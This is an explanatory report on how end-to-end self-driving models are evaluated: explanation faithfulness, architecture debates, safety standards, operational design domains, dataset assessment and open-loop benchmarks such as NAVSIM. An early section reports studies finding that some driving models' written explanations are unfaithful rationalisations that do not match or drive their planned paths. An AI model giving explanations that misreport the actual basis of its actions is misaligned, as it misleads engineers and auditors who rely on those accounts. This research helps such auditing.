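Wayve has tried to make its networks describe their driving decisions in words. LINGO-1, launched in September 2023, could answer questions and give reasons for its driving, according to Fortune (2023). Its successor, LINGO-2, also drives. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, a vision model turns camera images into tokens, which go into a language model along with the car's speed and route. The language model then produces both a driving path and a commentary.

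NVIDIA makes a stronger claim for its Alpamayo models in *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation*, presenting their explanations as a means of "transparency and safety auditing". For an audit, an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the path. A sentence such as "slowing for the pedestrian" can be true of the scene even when the car is slowing because the vehicle in front slowed.

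The architecture alone can make it likely that a driving model's written explanation doesn't reflect how it chose its path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, notes that some networks produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the text. The text is then a rationalisation, however sensible it sounds. Even where the text feeds into the path, the network may learn to ignore it.

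### Testing whether the explanations are faithful

Removing a model's written reasoning is one way to test whether the reasoning affects its driving. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the same vision-language model with different information and scored them on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real drives. Over three seconds of simulated driving, the version with images, written reasoning and data on the car's speed, recent path and route scored 92.4. The score was 92.6 without the reasoning and 92.5 without the reasoning or the images. A version with images and reasoning but no data on speed, path and route scored 79.2.

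These results partly reflect a weakness in the test. A blind network cannot brake for a pedestrian who has just stepped out, so its high score means that such events rarely mattered in those three seconds. Reasoning adds little where continuing the recent motion works. But when Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the written reasoning with a contradictory one, the score still barely changed, at 92.2. When they mirrored the car's recent path from left to right, the text in every output they inspected still gave the correct direction, while the planned path went the other way.

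Song and colleagues trained those models themselves. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested four models that other developers had released (*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, 2026). They edited each model's own text to change its meaning, for example replacing "stop to yield to the pedestrian" with a statement that the road was clear, and measured how far the path moved. Any change of wording can affect a network's output, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. In a separate test with unedited text, they counted how often the path ended on the side, left or right, that the text had announced.

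| Model and test data | Path shift when the meaning changed | Path shift with cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.01–0.20 m | 2.37 m | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.04–0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.07–0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.48–0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but changing the text's meaning hardly moved the path. Deleting the text moved the path more, by 0.45 metres on DriveLM and 0.67 metres on PhysicalAI-AV. A match between text and path is therefore poor evidence that the text caused the path, since both can follow from the same images and route. The fourth model, ORION, also responded more to missing text than to altered meaning.

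Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning of the text, but its path ended on the stated side less than half the time. That figure may exaggerate the mismatch because the model's explanations often concern small movements. For example, a car that nudges left around a truck on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. The experiment with edited text does not have this weakness. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, but the tested version of Alpamayo-R1 was not. That training may have strengthened the link between text and path, although other differences between the two models could also be responsible.

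Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the camera images. The explanations no longer mentioned the missing object, which suggests that the text depends on the scene. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right to nudging left while its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

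Better answers about cause and effect do not seem to go with better driving either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene affected the car, which could soon affect it (such as a pedestrian waiting beside a crossing) and which were irrelevant. The models' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the error in their paths (r = −0.1), though a result from only 13 models of very different designs is weak evidence about any one of them. The same researchers also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory text and saw no change in its path, but they tried this on a single scene. The larger experiment by Manalu and colleagues, which found a modest effect, is stronger evidence.

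None of these experiments covered LINGO or the AI Driver. An unfaithful explanation does not make a car unsafe, but it does limit how engineers can use the text. They can use it to search recordings for scenes with pedestrians, or treat a mismatch between text and path as a warning, although they cannot trace a fault with it the way they can with the messages between modules.

### The dispute over architecture

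Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice-president of AI, told Reuters that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee, as Claims Journal reports. Human drivers stay safe, he said, because they become more cautious when they do not know what will happen next. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that it is "naive" to expect engineers to be able to trace a complex intelligent machine's behavior to one line of code. He also thinks combining rules with a learned driver often gives "the worst of both worlds", or at least adds cost and complexity.

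Kendall says Wayve cannot simply add data "and hope that hallucinations go away", and that the architecture itself must support a safety case. Wayve has given few details of how its architecture does this.

Waymo has moved part of the way towards Wayve's approach. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company calls its early collection of specialised modules "modular spaghetti" and says such a system becomes impossible to maintain as it grows. It now prefers a few large models, but it still rejects a pure end-to-end design because of the risk of "black box failures" and regards a separate layer that checks every path as essential for Level 4. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale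 of operation.

Waymo did not publish the test results behind that statement, and Axios notes that stricter standards would favour the company with the longest record. Waymo's record is strong evidence that its combination works. But the combination also includes lidar, detailed maps and years of driverless operation, so the record does not show how much of the safety comes from the architecture.

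Mobileye argues for engineered redundancy. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), it said it was building two completely separate self-driving systems, so that one could take over if the other failed. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, Shashua presented a later version at the CES trade show in 2025 that fails only if at least two subsystems go wrong. He also acknowledged that if any one of three sensors can trigger braking, unnecessary braking becomes about three times as likely.

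The benefit depends on how independent the subsystems are. Suppose two subsystems each miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. If the misses are unrelated, both fail once in 100 million encounters. If 1% of the misses have a shared cause, such as a van that hides the pedestrian from every sensor, both fail about once in a million.

Mobileye also doubts that a developer can reach the necessary reliability by collecting failures and retraining. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine a million cars that each drive for an hour a day and fail once per million hours, with the failures spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of rare event. The fleet then has one failure a day, and a tenfold improvement means fixing 900 of the kinds, which they estimate would take about three years. On their assumptions, the expected time is actually a little over six years, because each repair makes the next new kind of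 failure take longer to appear. Simulation and deliberate searching could shorten it. The problem also affects modular stacks, which have to learn about rare objects too.

In 2023 Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua called the end-to-end approach neither necessary nor sufficient. By July 2025 Mobileye was describing its own system, in *Compound AI* (2025), as a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built parts. General Motors argues for a similar mixture in its own *Compound AI*. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much structure to keep and whether an independent part should be able to overrule the learned driving model.

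Nissan plans to put its own name on a car that Wayve's software drives, and its engineers are still assessing that software closely. Akashi's difficulty in seeing how it makes decisions is an example of the loss of inspection described above, as a customer experiences it. Khastgir, who thinks neither technology is inherently safer, is outside the industry but has some connection to Wayve. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes a joint project with the company on testing datasets for self-driving vehicles. Koopman regards Wayve's way of handling unusual situations as one of several approaches that may succeed, and expects that safe driverless operation across the United States will need new inventions whichever design a company chooses.

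## Deciding what safe enough means, and where

Before anyone tests an end-to-end driver, its developer has to state what the tests should prove and under what conditions. Osborne and Hawkins argue in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that specifying the conditions matters more for an autonomous system, because there may be no person to deal with surprises. A usable claim might read: "Version 12 of this software, in this model of car, with nobody supervising, on these London roads and in this weather, injures fewer people per kilometre than human drivers do there." Test results could disprove this claim. The comparison with human drivers is the hardest part to agree on.

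### Which drivers to compare with

The most common standard is that the car should be safer than a human driver, which engineers call a positive risk balance. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that developers usually measure it in deaths, though injuries and property damage matter too, and that the human figure should come from a comparable ODD. A national average that includes motorways is a poor measure of the risk of driving in central London.

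The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that impaired drivers cover 2% of the distance and cause 30% of the serious crashes. Everyone else then causes 70% of the serious crashes over 98% of the distance, which is 0.71 times the average rate. A system that crashes at 0.8 times the average rate would be 20% safer than average but still more dangerous than the average unimpaired driver.

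Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses another standard, that of a careful and competent driver. This standard concerns how the car behaves in each situation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that tracked the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. A fleet could occasionally make such mistakes and still be safer than average, but no competent driver would make them. But somebody has to decide what a careful driver would have done, and two careful drivers may pass the same row of parked vans at different speeds.

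Engineering standards use a third phrase, the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if it is unacceptable according to society's moral concepts. This definition can cover concerns that a crash count omits, but it sets no numerical limit. Koopman and Widen add that carmakers tend to reduce each hazard separately, with no explicit requirement to add up the remaining risk. A thousand hazards that each cause harm once in 100 million km together cause harm once in 100,000 km. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends calculating this total.

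### How a lower total can hide a higher risk

Suppose an automated fleet replaces human drivers in a city, with these invented results:

| People injured per 100 million km | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 60 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 22 |
| Cyclists | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 76 |

A driving model could reduce total injuries by 24% but increase injuries to cyclists by 60% through a small habit, such as moving 30 centimetres away from oncoming lorries and towards the cycle lane. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) discusses a patent for a car that adjusts its position within the lane. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody would have consented to the shift in risk.

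*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compared motion planners that account only for their own car's risk with planners that account for everyone's. Accounting for everyone's risk greatly reduced the risk to others and slightly increased the car's own. Engineers can set that balance directly in such a planner, but an end-to-end model learns it in training, so they have to measure it for each group of road users.

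Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that a better average is therefore not enough. Some of their evidence would barely show up in crash statistics. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. None definitively led to an injury, but 11 happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with a large number of emergency calls. In another case, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, then pulled over with the person trapped underneath. A human driver who did that could be negligent, however good their record. The American road-safety regulator also looks for patterns of specific defects, and has not historically weighed them against a vehicle's overall risk.

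The case for deploying automated cars as soon as they are safer than human drivers on average is that delay allows preventable injuries. The number depends on the size of the fleet. If human drivers injure 1,000 people a year on journeys that automated cars could take over, a fleet that is 20% safer would prevent 200 injuries a year, so a five-year delay would allow 1,000 preventable injuries. But new fleets are small. Fifteen cars that each drive 60,000 km a year cover 900,000 km in total. If human drivers injure one person per million kilometres, making that travel 20% safer prevents about one injury every five or six years. Delay therefore does little harm at first, unless early service speeds up later improvements, and much more once a developer could put thousands of cars on the road.

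A developer can also combine the standards by requiring fewer total injuries than unimpaired drivers cause on the same roads, no increase in injuries for any group of road users, and no repeated failure that a competent driver would avoid. Meeting all of these conditions takes more evidence, because injuries to one group, such as cyclists, are rarer than injuries overall. If the condition for cyclists is the obstacle, the developer can change the ODD to start on roads with few cyclists.

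### Writing an ODD for London

PAS 1883, a British specification, sorts the contents of an ODD under three headings. According to Claytex's *Understanding Operational Design Domain to create Informed Safety in Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*, scenery is everything that stays in place, environment is everything atmospheric, and dynamic elements are all the things that can move. An invented driverless service in London could use them like this:

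| Heading | Limits in the ODD | Conditions to test |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Named boroughs; speed limits up to 30 mph; no tunnels | A diversion that leads out of the area |
| Environment | Rain up to 10 mm an hour; no snow; lit streets at night | Rain at 9 and at 11 mm an hour; snow that starts mid-journey; a failed street lamp |
| Dynamic elements | Cyclists, buses, pedestrians and emergency vehicles | A cyclist on the left as the car turns left; a fire engine that crosses on red |

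The limits have to be measurable. Engineers can test a car just below and just above a limit of 10 mm of rain an hour, but they can't do this for "light rain" because it has no exact boundary. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle testing and simulation, adds that a formal ODD lets developers count how often each condition occurs and measure how well the car performs in it.

The next step is to write scenarios that cover the ODD. The University of York's *Defining operating scenarios* recommends checking them against data from cars in service, to catch situations they omit. Each scenario then becomes a test case. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* requires test cases to include an objective, inputs, steps, a platform and expected results. For the left turn, the inputs could be dusk, 5 mm of rain an hour, the car at 20 km/h and a cyclist 8 metres behind at 25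 km/h. The expected result is that the car does not cross the cyclist's path until the cyclist has passed. Engineers could run this test in simulation, then on a track with a dummy.

Testing every combination is impractical. Ten attributes with four values each give 1,048,576 combinations, and simulating one example of each for a minute would take about two years. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes listing every driving situation as impossible and proposes that tests cover all the essential scenarios instead. Somebody still has to decide which scenarios are essential. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the ODD from data, which could reveal combinations that experts overlooked, but not conditions that no car has recorded.

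The car also has to stay within its ODD. Koopman and Widen point out that a pilot decides whether the weather is fit for flying, whereas a driverless car must itself refuse to start a journey outside its limits and respond safely if conditions change suddenly. They cite an American investigation of a driver-assistance system involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. The eventual recall concerned weak enforcement of the ODD and weak checks on the driver's attention. An end-to-end model can produce a path for any image, including one of a snow-covered street, so engineers have to add a way to detect when conditions fall outside the ODD and test that as well.

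### What the engineering standards ask for

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, deals with faults, such as a broken camera cable or a software defect that disables the brakes. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether someone could still control the car. The rating determines how much protection the hazard needs. This method works for the computer and brakes of a car driven by a neural network, but not for the network's driving decisions, because the network can miss a half-hidden pedestrian even when the hardware and code run perfectly. The standard counts behaviour that departs from the design intent as a malfunction, but no document states how the car should respond to most scenes. The control rating is also hard to apply when no one is in the driving seat.

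ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. It deals with gaps in the specification and limits in the system's performance, which a triggering condition, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, can turn into dangerous behaviour. Engineers look for unknown dangerous scenarios, deal with them and repeat the search until the remaining risk is reasonable. This approach fits a learned driver's problems much better than one that covers only malfunctions. But Koopman and Widen note that the standard assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. The conditions that trigger a network's dangerous behaviour may also be combinations that nobody has a name for, and retraining can change them.

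ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, directly addresses AI in road vehicles. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, list its nine data properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. They add that it requires good coverage of the operating conditions but leaves other standards or experts to define the boundaries between categories. Imitation learning makes some of these properties hard to judge. For example, the rolling stops that Tesla removed from its training data may have been recorded accurately, but they would have taught the network to break the law.

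ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) is a guide to scenario-based testing. Engineers start from the traffic, look for factors that make harm more likely or more severe, and build test scenarios around them. Because the analysis depends little on how a system works inside, a regulator can reuse it for different cars. For the same reason, it leaves the limits of a machine-learning algorithm in classifying what the sensors detect to a separate analysis of the system. The standard also applies only to limited-access highways, so a London developer can use its method but cannot cite it as covering city streets.

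### OASISS and London's occasional snow

OASISS, short for ODD-based AI Safety in Autonomous Systems, is a framework for judging whether a developer's training and test data suit the place where the car will drive. WMG, the University of Warwick's manufacturing research group, developed it with Wayve in a £1.9 million project called DriveSafeAI. Innovate UK Business Connect's *DriveSafeAI* lists Wayve as the lead organisation, so the company helped design a test for data like its own. The University of Warwick says an independent advisory committee gives feedback on the work. The UN working party on automated vehicles has received WMG's *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025).

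The first step, completeness, compares the data with both the ODD and the target operational domain, meaning the conditions the car will meet. The University of Warwick gives the example of a system that is not designed for snow but will operate in London, where it sometimes snows. The framework still checks whether the data includes snow. When it snows, the right response may be for the car to leave traffic safely and stop.

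MATT3R, a company that sells driving data, describes the completeness scores as yes or no. The scores also cover "micro-parameters", such as the angle of the light or the wear on lane markings. Data can score yes for both snow and night without containing a snowy night, so developers also need to check combinations.

The second step, representativeness, asks whether conditions appear in the data as often as they do on the road. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, in their follow-up to OASISS, use this measure among others:

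D = ½ Σₖ |sₖ − tₖ|

Here sₖ is the share of the dataset in category k, and tₖ is that category's share of real driving. D is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have nothing in common. An example with invented figures shows why a developer needs both steps:

| Weather | London driving | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 85% | 90% | 70% |
| Rain | 14% | 10% | 25% |
| Snow | 1% | 0% | 5% |
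| D | | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Dataset A matches London better although it contains no snow. Dataset B scores worse because its developer deliberately added rain and snow, which may be the sensible choice. A perfectly representative set of 1,600 test scenarios would include 16 with snow. A car that fails one snow scenario in ten has a 19% chance of passing all 16 (0.9¹⁶). With 80 snow scenarios, the same proportion as in dataset B, that chance falls to about 1 in 4,600.

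The real share of each condition is also uncertain. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues estimate it as (n₀y + k) / (n₀ + n), where y is the share that experts expect, n₀ is the weight given to that expectation, and k is the number of times the condition appears in n observations. They try a range of weights and report the resulting range of estimates. Suppose experts expect 1% snow, but all 1,000 observed drives took place in summer. With weights from 5 to 20, the estimate runs from 0.005% to 0.02%, far below the true share. The method assumes independent observations, but drives from one season are not independent samples of the year. The researchers plan to relax that assumption.

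Their own worked example needs similar caution. It uses 1,600 synthetic scenarios with extra bad weather, night driving and city streets, yet D is only 0.0011 to 0.0045. These values rise in proportion to n₀ / (n₀ + 1,600), as they would if the scenarios themselves had been used as the observations of real driving. If so, the close match follows from the arithmetic, and D between the scenarios and the experts' expectation would be about 0.37. The researchers do warn that test data and estimates of real driving often share a source, which can hide biases common to both.

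The third step is the acceptability argument, in which the developer justifies any remaining gaps. If the data contains too little snow, the developer could show that the service closes when snow is forecast and that the car stops safely if the forecast is wrong. For dataset B, it could explain why it added rain and snow. The framework needs this flexibility, but the result depends on how rigorously the reviewer questions the argument, because neither step sets a universal pass mark.

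### Whether the model learned from the data

According to Warwick's announcement, OASISS "will determine whether a self-driving system or product is safe enough to operate". A check on data cannot show that a system is safe enough, because a network can train on snow without learning how to respond to it. If every recorded driver was already moving slowly when the snowy clip began, the network may learn to keep its current speed, the kind of causal confusion de Haan and colleagues described. It would then do well on those clips but continue at 45 km/h when snow started mid-journey.

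The categories used to describe an operating domain may also miss what affects the network's behaviour. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, observe that these categories are based on how people understand conditions to vary. People divide weather into rain and snow, for example, but a network may respond to the contrast between the kerb and the road, which fresh snow and bright sun can both reduce.

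Aviation has not solved the coverage problem either. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds no comprehensive process that meets the European regulator's requirements for both completeness and representativeness. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which uses Wayve's end-to-end system as its case study, calls for evidence about the requirements, the testers' competence and the monitoring of the model after release, as well as the data.

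Engineers can test whether snow data helped by training two copies of the network, one with the data and one without, and comparing how they drive in snow that neither has seen. The test drives must come from days and streets that are not in the training data, because neighbouring clips from a single snowfall look so similar that a network could pass by memorising the training clips.

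## Testing on recorded drives

The cheapest way to test an end-to-end driver is an open-loop test on recorded drives. Engineers usually score it with the average displacement error, also known as the L2 error, which is the average distance between the model's planned path and the human driver's:

ADE = (1/K) Σₖ ‖p̂ₖ − pₖ‖

As in the imitation loss, p̂ₖ and pₖ are the model's and the human driver's positions at step k, and K is the number of steps. The path distances given earlier for NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are errors of this kind. Some are measured only for the closest of six proposed paths, which is lenient because a car can drive only one.

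A path with a smaller error can be the more dangerous one. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is about to overtake a cyclist 0.6 metres wide, whose centre line is half a metre to the left of the car's. The human driver and two models all keep the same speed but move different distances to the right:

| | Human | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 s | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 1.0 m |
| After 2 s, level with the cyclist | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 2.5 m |
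| After 3 s | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 2.5 m |
| Average displacement error | | 0.7 m | 0.8 m |
| Gap to the cyclist | 0.8 m | None (collision) | 1.8 m |

Path A scores better than Path B even though it hits the cyclist. Path B is safe if nothing is coming the other way, but it scores worse because it leaves the cyclist more room than the human driver did.

### How well the error predicts driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs. They trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA simulator, varying the amount of data, network depth and training method. They scored each network's steering error on recorded drives, then had it attempt 25 trips in a town and weather it had not seen, while an expert program controlled the speed.

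Among the half of the models with the lowest error, squared steering error accounted for only about 15% of the variation in completed trips (a correlation of 0.39 in magnitude). Three networks had almost identical errors in the new town, 0.0065 or 0.0066, but completed 1, 9 and 14 of their 25 trips. A one-second mistake in a turn can end a trip but barely changes an error averaged over thousands of frames. In a closer comparison of two models with similar errors, one crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

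The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras angled to the left and right, which resemble the view from a car that has turned off course. With the original front camera alone, it rose to 0.65 when they checked only whether the network steered left, right or straight ahead.

That second improvement did not carry over to harder driving. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of one model on longer CARLA routes and compared their errors with a driving score that combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. The left-right-straight measure had a correlation of 0.22 with that score. Their own measure, which gives more weight to errors where the network is uncertain, had a correlation of 0.69. They detect uncertainty by switching off random parts of the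 network and seeing how much its output varies. However, the measure includes tuned weights and needs testing on other designs.

### Good scores without cameras

A model can also do well on recordings without any images of the road. Many researchers test on nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a small network on 21 numbers that described the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, plus a command to go left, right or straight on. The network received no camera images, yet its average error over three seconds was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading camera-based model. The command revealed part of the correct answer, because it was based on where the human driver went next.

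VAD did have a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference amounted to two or three cases out of 4,819. Researchers calculate this rate by placing a box the size of the car at each planned position and checking whether it overlaps another road user. The method was so coarse that it counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past positions as well. They also altered VAD's inputs and added a measure of how often a path crossed the edge of the road:

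| Model | Average error | Collisions | Crossed the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD with its speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

Giving VAD blank images added only 9 centimetres to its error, while giving it a false speed reading added almost 3 metres. The main reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing the current motion usually works. Song and colleagues found the same weakness in nuPlan.

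The road-edge measure does separate UniAD from the network without cameras, but it can also be misleading. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed reading to zero, the model planned to stay almost still, and its road-edge rate fell to 1.23%, lower than that of any model in the table. UniAD has an optional last step that moves the path away from other road users. In one version of the model, this step cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

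Cameras can still contribute despite these results. When Li and colleagues added map training to a simple camera-based model, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.59% to 0.89% overall, because turns made up only 13% of the test. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) accordingly defends open-loop testing as a fast development tool if researchers choose the test data and measures well.

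### NAVSIM

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that changes both the data and the score. Its developers removed scenes where holding a constant speed and direction worked well. They also removed scenes where the human's own path scored badly, often because of labelling errors. The model receives real sensor data from one moment and plans four seconds ahead. A simple simulator then moves the car along that path on a plan of the scene, while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score is

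PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, and otherwise 1.
- EP (ego progress) is the car's progress along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car ever comes too close to a collision, assuming it holds its speed and direction, and otherwise 1.
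- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration, and the rate at which it changes, stay within limits.

In the cyclist example, Path A now scores 0. If Path B makes 90% of the possible progress and passes every other check, it scores (4.5 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.96. *S2Planner* (2026) warns that engineers have to calculate the score for each scene before averaging. If a model causes a collision in one scene and leaves the road in another, it scores 0 in both, but multiplying its average NC and DAC over the two scenes would give 0.25.

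NAVSIM scores driving on a scale of 0 to 100. A network without cameras or lidar scores 65.6, models that use them score about 84, and human drivers score 94.8. The benchmark therefore detects whether a model uses its sensors.

NAVSIM's developers compared the NAVSIM scores of 151 planners, 37 rule-based and 114 learned, with the planners' results in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. NAVSIM's score predicted those results better than a displacement-based score did for all five types of planner. A later study, described below, measured a correlation of 0.83 for a similar one-stage test. Both comparisons probably overstate how well the method predicts closed-loop results, because its formula is adapted from nuPlan's closed-loop score. The planners also received the true positions of surrounding objects, so the correlation does not reflect mistakes in interpreting camera images.

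Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, avoided both problems by collecting published results for models that drive from sensor data. They compared NAVSIM scores with driving scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, but across only eight models. For displacement error, the correlation across seven models was too weak to be useful. They report it as −0.36, though the figures they list produce a correlation of −0.14.

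The parts of NAVSIM's score differed in how well they predicted the driving score. Progress had a correlation of 0.83 with it, and collision avoidance only 0.45, partly because all eight models had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the version of the driving score they used omits those penalties, so the cause remains unclear.

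NAVSIM's biggest omission is how other road users would react to the model's driving. If the model pulls out in front of a van, the recorded van doesn't brake, and if the van then hits the car from behind, NAVSIM doesn't count the collision as the car's fault. NAVSIM can also be too harsh on the model. If a recorded pedestrian crossed because the human driver slowed down, the pedestrian still walks out when the model doesn't slow, although a real one might have waited. The model also plans only once, so its errors can't compound. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classes NAVSIM as an open-loop test, despite its simulated scoring.

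### Pseudo-simulation

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage that tests whether a model can recover after it leaves the recorded path. This method is the basis of NAVSIM's second version, and it works as follows:

1. Before any model takes the test, software reconstructs each scene in three dimensions from the recording. It then creates images from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, up to 2 metres to either side.
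2. The model plans from the real images and receives a score, s₁. The formula now also covers traffic lights, direction of travel and lane keeping.
3. The model plans again from each set of synthetic images and receives a score, sᵢ, for each.
4. The final score gives most weight to the synthetic positions closest to where the model's first path ended.

The final score is

s = s₁ × (Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ), with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

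where dᵢ is the distance from the end of the first path to synthetic position i, and σ² is 0.1. With distances in metres, a position half a metre away has 29% of the weight of one exactly at the endpoint. Suppose a model scores 0.9 at first, then 0.8 from its own endpoint, but leaves the road when it starts half a metre to the left. Its second-stage score is 0.8 / 1.29 = 0.62, and its final score is 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.56.

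Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results in nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for the one-stage score. The two-stage score needed an average of 13 plans per scene, whereas an eight-second closed-loop run needs 80.

The second stage shows that a model can score much lower when it starts away from the human driver's path, a weakness that doesn't show up in ordinary recordings. One camera-based model scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on synthetic images from the same positions, but only 44.2 on synthetic images from shifted positions. Most of the drop therefore came from the change in position rather than from the use of synthetic images.

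Other vehicles now react to the car, but only by a simple rule that keeps them on the centre line of their lanes. Pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements. The score also leaves out any violation that the human driver committed in the same scene. This avoids penalising a model for crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle, but a model that copies a driver who ran a red light could also go unpenalised. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts driving on real roads. They compared it with another simulation, in which the planners again received the true positions of objects.

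### Catching regressions and choosing candidates

Recorded tests are most useful for catching regressions, where a new version of a model does worse than the old one. NAVSIM gives a deterministic model the same score every time, so any change in score comes from a change in the model. But the average score can hide serious failures. The standard test has about 12,000 scenes, so 100 new collisions would lower the average by at most about 0.8 points out of 100. Engineers should therefore check every scene that the old version passed and the new one fails.

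They can also use the scores to decide which models to test in simulation, as long as they ignore small differences. When NAVSIM's developers trained the same network three times from different random starting points, it scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. Comparisons between versions of one design are more reliable than comparisons between designs. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of networks, but they say the relationship does not hold across different architectures.

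Even among similar networks, the one with the best score may not drive best. Codevilla and colleagues made 12 comparisons, each among two to four variants of a network. The variant with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of them, while random choice would have picked the best driver in about 4. Scoring each steering error relative to the size of the turn identified the best driver in 10. Testing several high-scoring candidates in simulation is therefore more sensible than testing only the top one.

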